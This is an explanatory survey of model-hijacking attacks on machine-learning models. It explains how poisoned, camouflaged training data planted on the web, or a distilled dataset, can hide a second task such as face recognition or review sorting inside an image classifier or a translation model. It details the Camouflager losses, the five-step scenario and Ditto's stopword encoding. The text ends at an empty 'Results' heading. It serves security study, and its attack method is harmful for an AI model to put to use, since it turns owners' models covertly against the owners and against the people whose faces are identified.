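# Model hijacking through disguised data on the web

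## What is model hijacking, and how could a web crawl let it in?

Model hijacking is an attack in which an outsider plants training data that teaches someone else's model a second task. The model owner is the person or organisation that collects the data, trains the model and is responsible for it. Because the model still does the job it was built for, the owner has no obvious reason to look for a second task. The planted data can reach the owner in several ways, including through the open web, where many owners gather training data automatically.

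Suppose a company builds a free service that names the animal in a photograph. It trains the service on pictures collected from public web pages, including some that a stranger has altered. These look like ordinary photographs of horses and cats, but their pixels also carry the features of particular people's faces. The service works well, and the company releases it. The stranger then submits a new photograph of a face, altered in the same way to look like a horse. The service labels it "cat", which is the stranger's code for a person's name. The company is now running a face-recognition service that it would never have agreed to offer.

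The company is imaginary. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) introduced the attack and gave this example of misuse, in which an attacker turns a harmless image classifier into a tool for recognising faces in pornographic films.

### Classifiers, labels and crawled data

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, and a label is the name of one category. The model learns from a training set, a collection of examples each paired with the label it should receive. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Given a new picture, the classifier computes a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one.

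Hijacking is possible because nothing in this procedure checks what a label means. If enough pictures with some faint pattern are labelled "cat", the model will tend to output "cat" when the pattern appears, even if the picture doesn't show a cat.

Model owners crawl the web, using software to visit pages and copy their contents, because modern models need more examples than anyone could write or photograph to order. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion adjustable numbers may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. It warns that the size and variety of such collections give attackers a large surface to attack. Anthropic (2026) reports that it collected the crawled training data for its Claude Opus 5 model from March 2024 to July 2026, and that its crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available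 online data.

Sometimes the labels come from the web too. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) describes image classifiers trained on billions of Instagram pictures, with hashtags as labels and no manual curation. After further training, one of these models reached 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compared with 79.8% for the same kind of model without the Instagram data. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) continues with this method and notes that some hashtags describe the picture (#cat) while others are unrelated to it (#repost). Tolerating so many irrelevant labels is useful to a model's owner, but it also means that a mismatch between a picture and its label doesn't indicate an attack.

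### Poisoning, backdoors and hijacking

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data in order to change what a model learns. Attackers have put it to quite different uses.

The oldest use of tampered training data is sabotage. NIST describes a 2008 attack on spam filters that used spam emails full of words common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on them began to throw out good messages. An owner can usually detect sabotage because the model's accuracy falls. Other attackers want wrong answers on only a handful of chosen inputs and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

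A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The model gives an answer fixed in advance when the square is present and behaves normally otherwise.

In model hijacking, an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model learns a second task, which the attacker then uses to get answers they don't already have, such as whose face is in a new photograph. The owner's task is called the original task, and the attacker's is called the hijacking task. Salem and colleagues treat the backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the second task is the trivial one of giving every input with the trigger the same label. They use "data poisoning" only for sabotage, whereas NIST uses it for any attack through the training data. Hijacking is poisoning only in NIST's wider sense, because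 a successful hijack leaves the model's accuracy on the original task roughly unchanged.

Adversarial reprogramming can also get a second task out of a model, without poisoning anything. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took six trained ImageNet classifiers and computed for each a patterned frame to place around a small image. The frame made the classifiers count the squares in the image, with a different animal label standing for each number, and each classifier was right at least 97% of the time. The method also worked well for handwritten digits and moderately well (59% to 69%) for small photographs of objects. It is applied entirely after training, but computing the frame required access to the model's internal numbers, which an outsider rarely has. Salem and colleagues also point out that every query carries the same frame,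 so an owner who discovers it can block it. Camouflaged hijacking queries have no such element in common.

Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *SnatchML*, went further and did not alter the inputs. They fed photographs of faces to models trained on clean data to recognise emotions, then compared the outputs with those for reference photographs of known people. On a set of 40 people, the closest match was the right person more than 60% of the time for two of the four models, compared with 2.5% for guessing. They also call this hijacking, "without training access". A clean training set therefore does not guarantee that a model can be used for only one purpose. But this attacker needs the model's full list of scores or its internal state, and can use only what the model happened to learn. Poisoning lets the attacker choose the task and read the result from the final label alone.

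### From a web page to a hijacked model

The original paper, by Salem and colleagues (Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, 2022), assumed only that the attacker could poison the training data by some route, and argued that the attack therefore applies wherever poisoning does. Its example was federated learning, in which many parties train one model together and each contributes updates computed from its own data. *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) extended hijacking from image models to models that generate text, and described a route through the web. The attacker camouflages the data, releases it online and waits for a model owner to crawl it. Si and colleagues did not test that route, but mixed the disguised sentences into standard datasets themselves.

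Put together, the scenario has five steps.

1. The attacker prepares a hijacking dataset, that is, examples of the second task with their correct answers, and draws up a code pairing each of its labels with one of the owner's. All of this is private and the owner sees none of it. The attacker does have to know or guess the owner's labels, and the hijacking task can have no more categories than the original task. Salem and colleagues tried to get round this limit with a layered scheme, and the success rate fell below 30%.

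2. The attacker disguises the data. For images, a purpose-built neural network blends each hijacking sample with one from a hijackee dataset, a set of ordinary pictures whose appearance the attacker wants to copy. The result is a camouflaged sample. This step takes computing power and some idea of what the owner's data look like, but no knowledge of the owner's model. The owner still sees nothing.

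3. The attacker publishes the samples. Here the attacker must control some piece of the web, and also whatever text the owner will later treat as the label. The material is now in public view, so the owner could inspect it, but it sits among billions of other items and looks like them.

4. The owner's crawler collects the samples and the owner trains on them. The attacker controls nothing at this point: not whether the crawler visits, not what the filters discard, and not the poisoning rate, which is the attacker's share of the final training set. The owner holds every file and can examine any of them. The routine check, accuracy on the original task, will show nothing unusual if the attack has worked.

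5. The attacker queries the finished model. This requires access to it, typically through a public service, and for images it requires the same disguise again. If *C* is the disguise, *M* the model and *m* the code from hijacking labels to the owner's labels, then the attacker's answer for a new input *x* is *m*⁻¹(*M*(*C*(*x*))). The owner's logs show an ordinary-looking picture going in and an ordinary label coming out.

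The attack depends on the label as well as the picture, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the code pairs a certain face with "cat" and the camouflaged picture looks like a horse. A paid annotator would label it "horse", and the model would not learn the pairing the attacker intended. NIST uses the term "clean-label" for attacks in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, and considers that assumption realistic in many settings. Image hijacking as Salem and colleagues designed it assumes that the attacker supplies both. A crawl can make this possible when the owner takes labels from hashtags or captions, as the Instagram projects did, but not when the owner crawls only the pictures and has staff label them.

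Hijacking works somewhat differently with text. Si and colleagues attacked translation and summarisation models, where the "label" for each training sentence is another piece of text. They left the input sentences unchanged and hid the signal in the output text, through the choice of common words such as articles and conjunctions. To use the hijacked model, the attacker submits a normal sentence, which needs no disguise, and counts those words in the model's output.

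Later work has proposed other routes for the attack. *Vera Verto* (Zhang, Salem and colleagues, 2024), which hid a text-sorting task inside image classifiers, mentions users who contribute data, companies that supply computing power, and intrusion. In *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker releases a small, ready-made dataset on an open platform, and a model's owner uses it to save training time. That owner trains only on the attacker's dataset, whereas in a crawl the attacker's samples are mixed with everyone else's, so the web is the harder of these two routes.

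### What counts as a successful hijack

Salem and colleagues set four requirements.

1. The hijacked model performs its original task as well as an unpoisoned model would, or better. Performance on the original task is the model's utility.
2. The hijacking data are camouflaged to resemble the hijackee dataset.
3. The model classifies camouflaged samples correctly for the hijacking task. Its accuracy there is the attack success rate.
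4. The model does much worse, close to guessing, on hijacking samples that nobody has camouflaged.

The fourth requirement, that the model fail at the attacker's task when inputs are undisguised, is meant to keep the attack secret. If the animal classifier consistently sorted undisguised faces by person, anyone who uploaded a few portraits might notice. Si and colleagues keep only the other three requirements, since their attack uses unaltered queries and could hardly meet the fourth. Shi and colleagues have a different set of four, which includes needing as few samples as possible and working on whatever kind of model the owner chooses. These two would matter a good deal to an attacker relying on a crawler.

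Requirements 1 and 3 conflict in principle, because one model has to learn two tasks from the same labels. The conflict had little effect in the easiest case, where Salem and colleagues hid handwritten digits in the training data of a classifier for ten kinds of object. The model classified 99% of the disguised digits correctly and lost about half a percentage point of accuracy on its original task.

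### Who is harmed

According to the papers, hijacking can harm the model's owner in two ways. Zhang and colleagues consider the first, accountability risk, the main threat. The owner takes the blame for an illegal or unethical service that the model provides without the owner's knowledge. Si and colleagues imagine an attacker using a hijacked translation model that grades the toxicity of writing to run a public contest for the most toxic entry.

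The second harm is parasitic computing, in which the owner pays to run a model that the attacker uses for free. Elsayed and colleagues had warned of both harms before hijacking was proposed, in their work on reprogramming. They said an attacker could reprogram a model to steal computing resources, for instance to solve the puzzles that keep spammers from opening accounts, or to make a provider's system do things the provider's own ethical rules forbid.

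Parasitic computing saves an attacker little money. Salem and colleagues quote Google's prices for hosting a model in Europe at $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, or roughly $80 to $1,760 for a month of continuous use. The attacker must weigh that saving against the cost of building the disguise and, for images, of applying it to every query. Zhang and colleagues argue that the financial case for hijacking is stronger for language tasks, where it is expensive for attackers to train their own model, and that attackers can reuse the disguising network.

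Accountability risk does not depend on prices, but it is hard to reconcile with the need for secrecy. A hijack that meets the fourth requirement is invisible to anyone without the attacker's disguise and code, so nobody can blame the owner until the attacker shares them or demonstrates the hidden service in public. Either step also shows the owner what to look for.

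## How can hijacking data be made to look like ordinary images?

An attacker could try to hijack an image classifier without disguising the added data. To make an object classifier recognise handwritten digits, for example, the attacker would add pictures of digits to its training data and label every 3 "cat", every 5 "dog" and so on. Salem and colleagues tried this as a comparison, and in their main tests it had higher success rates than the disguised versions. But anyone who scrolled through the training set would find grey digits among colour photographs of cats and trucks. Disguising the digits makes them much harder to spot but somewhat reduces accuracy.

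### The Camouflager

Salem and colleagues call the network that blends a hijacking sample with an ordinary picture the "Camouflager". Its output should look like the ordinary picture to a person, but a classifier should process it much as it would the hijacking sample.

A picture can look ordinary and still work as hijacking data because people and classifiers respond to different things in it. A classifier passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The numbers that come out near the end are the picture's features, and the label depends on them. Changing many pixels slightly can change the features a lot, even when a person would hardly notice.

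The Camouflager has two encoders and one decoder. Each encoder condenses one of the two input pictures into a shorter list of numbers, using four convolutional layers, which scan for small local patterns such as edges. The decoder joins the two lists end to end and builds a full-sized picture from them:

*c* = *D*(*E*₁(*o*), *E*₂(*h*))

Here *o* is the ordinary picture from the hijackee dataset, *h* is the hijacking sample, and *c* is the camouflaged sample. *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the encoders, and *D* is the decoder.

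To train the Camouflager, the attacker also needs a way to measure features. An outsider usually can't look inside the owner's model, so Salem and colleagues used MobileNetV2, a small and widely available classifier, and read the features from its second-to-last layer. This separate network is the feature extractor, *F*. An attacker with access to the owner's model could use that instead.

Training then adjusts the encoders and the decoder to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Salem and colleagues built their loss from three terms, in which the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers:

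- **Visual loss:** ‖*c* − *o*‖. This is the difference, pixel by pixel, between the camouflaged sample and the ordinary picture. Keeping it small makes the two look alike.
- **Semantic loss:** ‖*F*(*c*) − *F*(*h*)‖. This is the difference between the features of the camouflaged sample and those of the hijacking sample. Keeping it small means that the digit's features survive the disguise.
- **Adverse semantic loss:** −‖*F*(*c*) − *F*(*o*)‖. This compares the features of the camouflaged sample with those of the ordinary picture. Because of the minus sign, training makes the difference as large as it can, which moves the sample's features away from those of the picture it imitates.

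The basic attack, Chameleon, adds the visual and semantic losses together, while Adverse Chameleon adds all three. Because the visual and semantic losses conflict, training settles on a compromise between copying the ordinary picture exactly, which would bring the visual loss to zero but lose the digit, and copying the digit, which would bring the semantic loss to zero but lose the disguise.

The attacker randomly re-pairs the ordinary pictures and hijacking samples in every round of training so that the Camouflager learns to put any digit into any picture. The formulas don't include the owner's model, so an attacker can train one Camouflager and use it against several owners whose pictures look similar.

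### One digit, from disguise to answer

To disguise a handwritten 3, for example, the attacker first pairs each digit with an object category. Salem and colleagues matched them by position, so 3, the fourth digit counting from 0, went with "cat", the fourth category in their object dataset. Any other pairing would work if the attacker used it consistently.

The attacker then picks an ordinary picture at random, say a truck, and runs it and the 3 through the Camouflager. The output looks like a truck with some blemishes, but its features, as MobileNetV2 computes them, are close to those of a 3. The attacker labels it "cat" and adds it to the training data with thousands of others. Some are 3s disguised as ships, frogs and aeroplanes, which are also labelled "cat". Others are 5s disguised in the same way, which are all labelled "dog".

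The owner's classifier trains on the whole mixture. It learns to recognize cats from the real photographs. But images of trucks, ships and frogs are also labeled "cat", and they share only the trace of a 3. To fit those labels, the classifier has to learn the trace as well.

Later, to identify the digit in a new scan, the attacker hides the scan in any ordinary picture and submits the result to the owner's service. The service returns "cat", which stands for 3 in the code.

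The hijack does not work if the attacker submits the same scan without the disguise. In Salem and colleagues' tests, the hijacked models classified undisguised digits correctly about 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten digits. This suggests that the models had learned to read one particular Camouflager's marks, not handwriting, so the attacker has to keep that Camouflager for as long as the hijack is in use.

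### The first experiments

Salem and colleagues used three standard datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. From CelebA they made a task with eight categories, one for each combination of three attributes: heavy makeup, smiling, and mouth slightly open. The face task therefore sorts faces by appearance. Salem and colleagues did not test a hidden task that identifies people, although that is the misuse they warn about.

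The owner's model in the main tests was a ResNet18, a common medium-sized classifier. For the hijackee dataset, Salem and colleagues drew about 1,000 pictures from the owner's dataset. They trained the Camouflager on these and 10,000 hijacking samples, then used it to make 40,000 camouflaged samples. Each ordinary picture must therefore have appeared some 40 times in the poison, with something different hidden in it each time. The poisoning rate was 44% for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, and 50% for CelebA, where the owner had 40,000.

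The results of Salem and colleagues, in percent, were as follows. The first two rows use Chameleon and the others use Adverse Chameleon.

| Hidden task and owner's model | Original task, clean model | Original task, hijacked model | Attack success, no disguise | Attack success, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in an object classifier (CIFAR-10) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Digits in a face classifier (CelebA) | 80.4 | 81.6 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
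| Faces in an object classifier | 89.7 | 85.9 | 80.0 | 73.7 |
| Objects in a face classifier | 80.4 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 56.8 |

Digits were easy to hide, and the face classifier even improved at its original task. Salem and colleagues think the extra data kept the model from fitting its own training pictures too closely, and note that earlier research on backdoors found the same effect.

Faces were harder to hide than digits. With Chameleon alone, faces hidden in the object classifier had a success rate of 65.7%, compared with 80% for undisguised faces. Salem and colleagues gave two reasons. A face contains more detail than a digit, and photographs of faces resemble photographs of objects more than either resembles a scanned digit. Features of the ordinary picture then interfere with those of the hidden face. Adding the adverse semantic loss, which addresses this interference, raised the success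 rate to 73.7%.

That attack lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by 3.8 points, from 89.7% to 85.9%, which Salem and colleagues call negligible. An owner who had trained the same model on clean data would probably notice the drop, but one who had trained only on the poisoned set would have nothing to compare the 85.9% with.

### Problems with the published figures

Salem and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the last two rows of the table. The passage reporting the Adverse Chameleon results gives 80.0% and 73.7% for objects hidden in a face classifier, but the introduction, the conclusion and several later tests give 73.7% for faces hidden in an object classifier. The start of the section containing that passage also implies 80% for undisguised faces in an object classifier. The passage seems to have swapped the two directions, and the table above corrects for this. The success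 rate for objects in a face classifier appears as 56.8% in one place and 58.6% in another, which looks like two transposed digits. The peer-reviewed version of the paper repeats both errors.

A harder problem is that the face classifier has only eight categories, while MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten each. If each digit needs its own label, at most eight of the ten digits can have one, and the success rate couldn't go much above 80%. The reported rate is 99.5%. Perhaps the team used only eight digits or gave the face model extra labels, but the paper contains no explanation. The tests on the object classifier don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

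Salem and colleagues also overstate how much the disguise helps. They took 1,000 samples, computed the distance from each to the most similar ordinary picture, and averaged the results. For digits, camouflage reduced the average distance from 0.93 to 0.51 with CIFAR-10 and from 1.2 to 0.77 with CelebA. They describe these as reductions of 82% and 56%. The correct figures are 45% and 36%. (They seem to have divided by the smaller number: 0.93 is 82% more than 0.51.)

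Distance is an indirect measure of whether a person would be fooled. Salem and colleagues also showed example pictures and plots in which camouflaged samples fall among the ordinary ones, but they did not ask people to pick out the camouflaged samples. They list visible, unnatural artefacts as a limitation of the attack. Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes all three people who introduced the attack, later wrote that the digits are visible in the 2021 pictures. The headline result of 99% therefore comes from a disguise that might fool someone at a quick glance but probably not on a careful look.

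### How much the attacker has to supply

For digits, Salem and colleagues got the same 99% success rate with 10,000 poison images (a poisoning rate of 17%) as with 40,000. They didn't try fewer, so their tests don't show where the attack begins to fail. The attack needed more images for faces, where halving the number from 40,000 to 20,000 (28%) lowered the success rate by about ten points, to 63.2%. The owner's accuracy recovered slightly, from 85.9% to 86.7%.

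The attacker needs few ordinary pictures to copy. When Salem and colleagues hid faces in the object classifier, a hijackee dataset of 10 pictures gave a success rate of 44.7%, 100 pictures gave 60.5%, and 1,000 gave 73.7%. With 10,000, the rate fell to 65.8%. This drop, which they don't explain, suggests that differences of several points between these tests may be partly due to chance.

The type of model the owner trained made little difference. With two other designs, GoogLeNet and VGG16, the success rate stayed above 99% for digits and 70% for faces, and the owner's model lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. The attacker's choice of feature extractor mattered more. In a slightly different set-up, Salem and colleagues replaced MobileNetV2 with MnasNet, which is faster, and the success rate was 80.7% for digits and 60.5% for faces. An attacker who can't test against the owner's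 model wouldn't know which extractor would work better.

Salem and colleagues also tested whether a Camouflager works on a dataset other than the one it was built for, using the Camouflagers from the CIFAR-10 tests against a classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The success rate was 99.5% for digits and 76.3% for faces, at least as high as before. Accuracy on the owner's task was 81.8% and 78.6%, but they give no figure for a clean CIFAR-100 model, so it is unknown how much the attack reduced accuracy. The test was also fairly easy, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have similar distributions, as Shi and colleagues later found by plotting samples from both. An attacker who had to guess what a company's private photographs look like could end up using a much less similar dataset.

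### The limit on the number of classes

The hijacking task can have no more categories than the original one, so an attacker who hijacks a ten-label classifier can distinguish at most ten things. This seriously limits the misuse that most worries Salem and colleagues, because a face-recognition service that can recognize only ten faces is not very useful.

As a workaround, researchers tried a layered scheme that uses two queries for each answer. Suppose the attacker wants to distinguish 50 people with a ten-label model. The attacker divides them into five groups of ten and gives each group its own coloured square. The first query contains only the camouflaged face, and the model returns a label that stands for the group. For the second query, the attacker adds that group's square to the corner of the picture, and the same ten labels now stand for the ten people in the group. The model has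 to learn both steps, so the poisoned data includes samples without squares, labelled by group, and samples with squares, labelled by person.

The success rate fell below 30% in the test that hid digits in the CIFAR-10 classifier, and performance on the original task did not drop much. The squares would also give the owner something to search for, since camouflaged samples otherwise have no common element.

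### Vera Verto: hiding text inside pictures

For the text-sorting attack in *Vera Verto*, Zhang and colleagues built a network called the Blender, which combines a text with an ordinary picture called the container image. BERT, a language model, first turns the text into a long list of numbers. A small network called the adapter then reshapes the list so that it can be combined with the picture. The rest of the design is much like the Camouflager's, with one or two encoders and a decoder that outputs the fused picture.

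The two losses are also familiar, except that they use squared differences. If *p* is the container image, *t* is the text and *f* is the fused picture, the visual loss is ‖*f* − *p*‖². The semantic loss is harder to define, because there is no obvious way to compare the features of a sentence with those of a picture. Zhang and colleagues added a layer, *L*, that converts the text's features into a list of the same length as the picture's, and trained it together with the Blender. With *B* for BERT, *A* for the adapter and *F* for the image feature extractor, the semantic loss is:

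‖*L*(*A*(*B*(*t*))) − *F*(*f*)‖²

The hidden tasks used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, rated one to five stars, and Chinese news articles from Sogou in five categories. In one example, a one-star review of a dental practice is hidden in pictures of a bird, a dog and a horse, all labeled "airplane", which stands for one star.

Zhang and colleagues needed far less poisoned data than Salem and colleagues had used. They made 5,000 fused pictures from 100 container images, using each container about 50 times. They tested the attack on classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a smaller set of object photographs. The hijacked models sorted news articles correctly 94% to 95% of the time and reviews 65% to 68% of the time. Star ratings are hard to predict even for an ordinary text classifier. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on the full set of reviews did only one to four points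 better. The attack lowered the models' accuracy on their original image tasks by less than two points.

Halving the poison to 2,500 pictures lowered the success rate for reviews on CIFAR-10 to below 60%, and using more than 5,000 brought no improvement. Zhang and colleagues report poisoning rates of 4.2% for 2,500 pictures and 8.3% for 5,000, but they divided by the number of clean pictures alone. With their count of 60,000 clean pictures, the poison makes up 4.0% and 7.7% of the final training set. The same 5,000 pictures made up half of the training set for STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training pictures of its own.

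The attack also worked well on a much simpler type of network that could reach only 53% on its original task, so a small or weak model is apparently no safer. The team ran this test to check their assumption that hijacking works because large models have spare capacity, and the result went against it.

The attacker doesn't need any access to training beyond supplying poisoned data, provided that the attacker's labels come with it. The attack could therefore in principle work through published data, though the labels might not survive a crawl. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match the pictures and that a person checking them could become suspicious. They suggest using container images that are hard to identify, so that a wrong label stands out less, but they report no test of whether this deceives anyone.

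The Blender also weakens one supposed motive for hijacking, which is to steal computing power. Zhang and colleagues first trained BERT further on the hijacking texts, and without this step the success rate fell sharply. But a BERT model trained this way is already most of a working text classifier, and they had to remove its last layer to build the Blender. The attacker must also run the model again for every query. Someone who can do all this has little reason to steal an image classifier's computing power, so accountability risk remains the main concern.

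### CAMH: an attacker who controls the training

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CAMH*, removed the limit on the number of classes, but they assumed a much more powerful attacker, one who trains the model. For example, a company might outsource training to a dishonest contractor or download a finished model that the attacker uploaded to a public marketplace. In their scenario, the attacker has complete control over training and also sees the model's raw scores for every label. An attacker who only publishes data on the web has neither that control nor access to the scores.

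The method rests on the fact that a classifier's scores carry more information than its final label. A ten-label model puts out ten numbers, and different patterns among those numbers can stand for far more than ten things. He and colleagues add a private layer that takes the owner's scores as input and converts them into scores for the hijacking task. The attacker keeps this layer and delivers only the model. If *f* is the delivered model, *g* the private layer and *δ* a fixed pattern of noise, the attacker's answer for an input *x* comes from:

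*g*(*f*(*x* + *δ*))

The noise makes hijacking samples statistically more like the owner's data, but a house number with the noise added is still plainly a house number. The samples don't need a disguise because the attacker does the training, so the owner never sees them. Each round of training first improves the model on the original task, then turns to the hijacking task and adjusts the private layer and the noise.

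He and colleagues report ratios instead of plain accuracy. The hijacked models kept about 98% or more of a clean model's accuracy on the original task. On the hijacking task, most reached over 85% of the accuracy of a model trained for that task alone. These ratios can't be compared directly with the attack success rates in the other papers. In their tests, a clean ResNet18 gets only 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so a ratio of 85% there would mean an accuracy of about 52%.

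The private layer overcomes the class limit. The ratio was 85% with 43 types of traffic sign hidden in a ten-label classifier for photographs of house numbers, and just over 60% with the same signs hidden in a classifier for handwritten digits. Where the two tasks had the same number of classes, the private layer and the noise added little. He and colleagues hid house numbers in a handwritten-digit classifier and got a ratio of 92.2% by training a ResNet18 on both tasks without either addition. Adding the layer and the noise raised it to 94.7%. Most of the success in that test came from being able to train the model on undisguised data.

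He and colleagues also ran Chameleon and Adverse Chameleon for comparison, with 20,000 poison images. Both failed almost completely when the task was to hide house numbers in a handwritten-digit classifier, with ratios below 10%, but did better in the opposite direction. A plausible reason is that a picture of a handwritten digit is mostly blank, which leaves little room to hide a colour photograph. Some of the failure could also come from the reconstruction of the attacks. He and colleagues say they rebuilt them from the published descriptions because the code was not public, although Salem and colleagues' paper includes a link to code. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the 99% for digits in CIFAR-10 applies to every pair of tasks.

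### Osmosis Distillation: a small dataset that belongs to the attacker

Shi and colleagues imagine an attacker who uses dataset distillation to compress a large training set into a small, ready-made synthetic one. The model owner then uses this small dataset to adapt an existing model.

The attack begins with a network called the Transporter, which is close to the Camouflager. It has two encoders and a decoder, and its loss is the Chameleon loss with adjustable weights:

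*λ*₁‖*c* − *o*‖ + *λ*₂‖*F*(*c*) − *F*(*h*)‖

A larger *λ*₁ gives a better disguise, and a larger *λ*₂ gives a stronger hidden task.

Shi and colleagues then distil the camouflaged pictures in three steps. First, they cut each picture into patches, score the patches by how well a trained classifier can still recognise the right category, and join the four best into one new picture. Second, they replace each single label with a soft label, which is a list of probabilities for all the categories. Third, they adjust the new pictures by trajectory matching. They train one model on the small set and another on the large set, compare the models' internal numbers along the way, and change the small set until the numbers nearly agree. Without trajectory matching, the success rate was much lower.

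With 50 pictures per class, or about 500 for a ten-class task, the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on every ten-class task and more than 64% on the 100-class ones. With 25 per class, it still succeeded more than 84% of the time on the ten-class tasks. The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of model the owner will use. Shi and colleagues used a ResNet18 to distill digits hidden in CIFAR-10, and the resulting data hijacked three other model designs at rates between 95.5% and 97.9%.

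Shi and colleagues report that hijacking lowers accuracy on the owner's task by at most 1.52 points, but the clean model they used for comparison was also trained on distilled data. Their hijacked CIFAR-10 classifiers were at most about 68% accurate, whereas an ordinary ResNet18 reached 88% in He and colleagues' tests. The hijack could go unnoticed only if the owner accepted that lower accuracy in exchange for faster training.

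When Shi and colleagues hid CIFAR-10 as the secret task inside a CIFAR-100 classifier, the success rate was above 97%. This is hard to explain, because the distilled models do much worse on CIFAR-10 when it is their official task. Shi and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity of the two datasets, but Salem and colleagues had found that similar datasets make hijacking harder. Until someone reproduces the test, it is weak evidence that similarity helps.

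The attacker in this scenario only publishes data and doesn't control training, so the attack depends on the model's owner choosing the attacker's dataset and using it with its labels. A crawler that gathered the pictures one by one would lose the soft labels, because a caption or hashtag doesn't contain a list of probabilities. Pictures made of four joined patches may pass in a synthetic dataset, where buyers expect odd images, but they would look out of place among ordinary photographs.

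The number of samples is small, but the poisoning rate is still 100% if the owner trains on nothing else. When Shi and colleagues mixed in real data, the success rate fell only a little while the proportion of real data was 50% or less, and dropped sharply once it passed 70%. They don't define the proportion precisely. If it means the share of the whole training set, the attacker needs to supply roughly 30% of the data, more than Salem and colleagues needed for digits.

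## How can hijacking data be hidden in ordinary text?

The Camouflager disguises a digit by changing thousands of pixel values slightly. An attacker can't do that to a sentence, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. The attacker can only swap, add or delete whole words, which is visible and may alter what the sentence means. Si and colleagues add that the gradual adjustment used to disguise images works poorly on separate words.

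When a model writes text, the attacker also needs a way to read the hidden answer from its output. An image classifier returns one label, which the attacker's code converts into the hidden answer, but a translation model returns a sentence. If the hidden task is to judge whether a film review is favourable, for example, the attacker has to extract "positive" or "negative" from a German translation.

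Si and colleagues solved both problems with an attack they named Ditto, which leaves the input unchanged and hides the answer in the output. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and an article many acceptable summaries, so an attacker has some freedom in choosing the words.

### How Ditto alters the output

A translation model learns from pairs, such as an English sentence and its German translation. Ditto produces pairs in which the English side is an unaltered film review and the German side carries the review's hidden label.

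1. The attacker runs each labelled review through a public model that does the same job as the owner's, such as Google Translate. This gives a plain translation.

2. The attacker divides the language's stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "but", into one set per hidden label. Si and colleagues used 232 German stopwords, so a task with two labels had 116 words for each.

3. A masked language model, which is a model trained to fill in blanks, suggests places for those words. Ditto blanks out one word of the translation, or opens a gap between two words, and uses the model's likely fillers to make a batch of candidate sentences.

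4. Ditto scores the candidates, keeps the best one and moves to the next position. It goes through the whole sentence several times, from 5 rounds for short review phrases to 25 for full-length reviews.

The score has two parts. Let *y*₀ be the plain translation, *y* a candidate, |*y*| its length in words, and *H* the word set for the review's label. Let *e*(*y*) be the list of numbers with which the masked language model represents a sentence. Then:

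- **Semantic objective:** *S*sem = cos(*e*(*y*), *e*(*y*₀)). This is the cosine similarity of the two sentences, which is 1 when their representations point in the same direction. Keeping it high preserves the meaning.
- **Hijacking objective:** *S*hij = (number of words in *y* that belong to *H*) / |*y*|. Keeping it high strengthens the hidden signal.

Ditto picks the candidate with the highest total score, *S*sem + *S*hij. (Si and colleagues call *S*sem a "distance", but the method only makes sense if a higher value means a closer match.) The two scores conflict much as the visual and semantic losses do for images, because the plain translation has a perfect semantic score but usually a weak hijacking signal.

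To use the hijacked model, the attacker submits a new review, unaltered, and checks which set's words are more common in the translation. Rare words count for more than frequent ones. Each stopword *w* has the weight

*F*(*w*) = 1 − count(*w*) / *N*

where count(*w*) is the number of times the word appears in the attacker's plain translations, and *N* is the number of times all the stopwords appear there. The attacker adds up the weights for each set, and the set with the higher total gives the answer.

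### A small example

Suppose a company's service translates Spanish into English, and an attacker wants it to sort film reviews. The attacker uses two invented sets of four words:

- Positive: this, its, and, with
- Negative: the, a, but, of

The plain translation of one favourable review is "The film has a clever plot and the ending is happy." Only one of its eleven words, "and", is in the positive set, so its total score is 1 + 1/11, or about 1.09. Ditto might change the sentence to "This film has its clever plot and this ending is happy", which has four words in the positive set. If the similarity to the plain translation is 0.95, the total is 0.95 + 4/11, or about 1.31, so Ditto selects the new version. The English is slightly odd but understandable.

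The owner's model trains on thousands of such pairs along with its normal data. The attacker then submits two new Spanish reviews. Suppose the eight words appeared 1,000 times in the attacker's plain translations, including 300 times for "the" and 40 times for "its". The weight of "the" is then 0.70, and the weight of "its" is 0.96. With similar weights for the other words, the count might come out like this:

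| Translation returned by the service | Positive words | Negative words | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This story has a slow start, but its actors and this music save it." | 4 (weight 3.69) | 2 (weight 1.75) | Positive |
| "The acting is fine, but the plot of this film is a mess." | 1 (weight 0.94) | 5 (weight 4.05) | Negative |

The model apparently learns to recognise the kind of text in the attacker's examples, and it switches tasks without any instruction in the query. Si and colleagues tested this with two hidden tasks in one model, one for short phrases from film reviews and one for full-length reviews. When they reversed the meaning of the word sets for one task, the success rates fell by only one to three points, so the model could distinguish the two kinds of text. When two simulated attackers used opposite meanings for the same short phrases, the success rate dropped to 49%, no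 better than guessing.

This also means that anyone who uses the service to translate a film review will get the altered wording.

### Results

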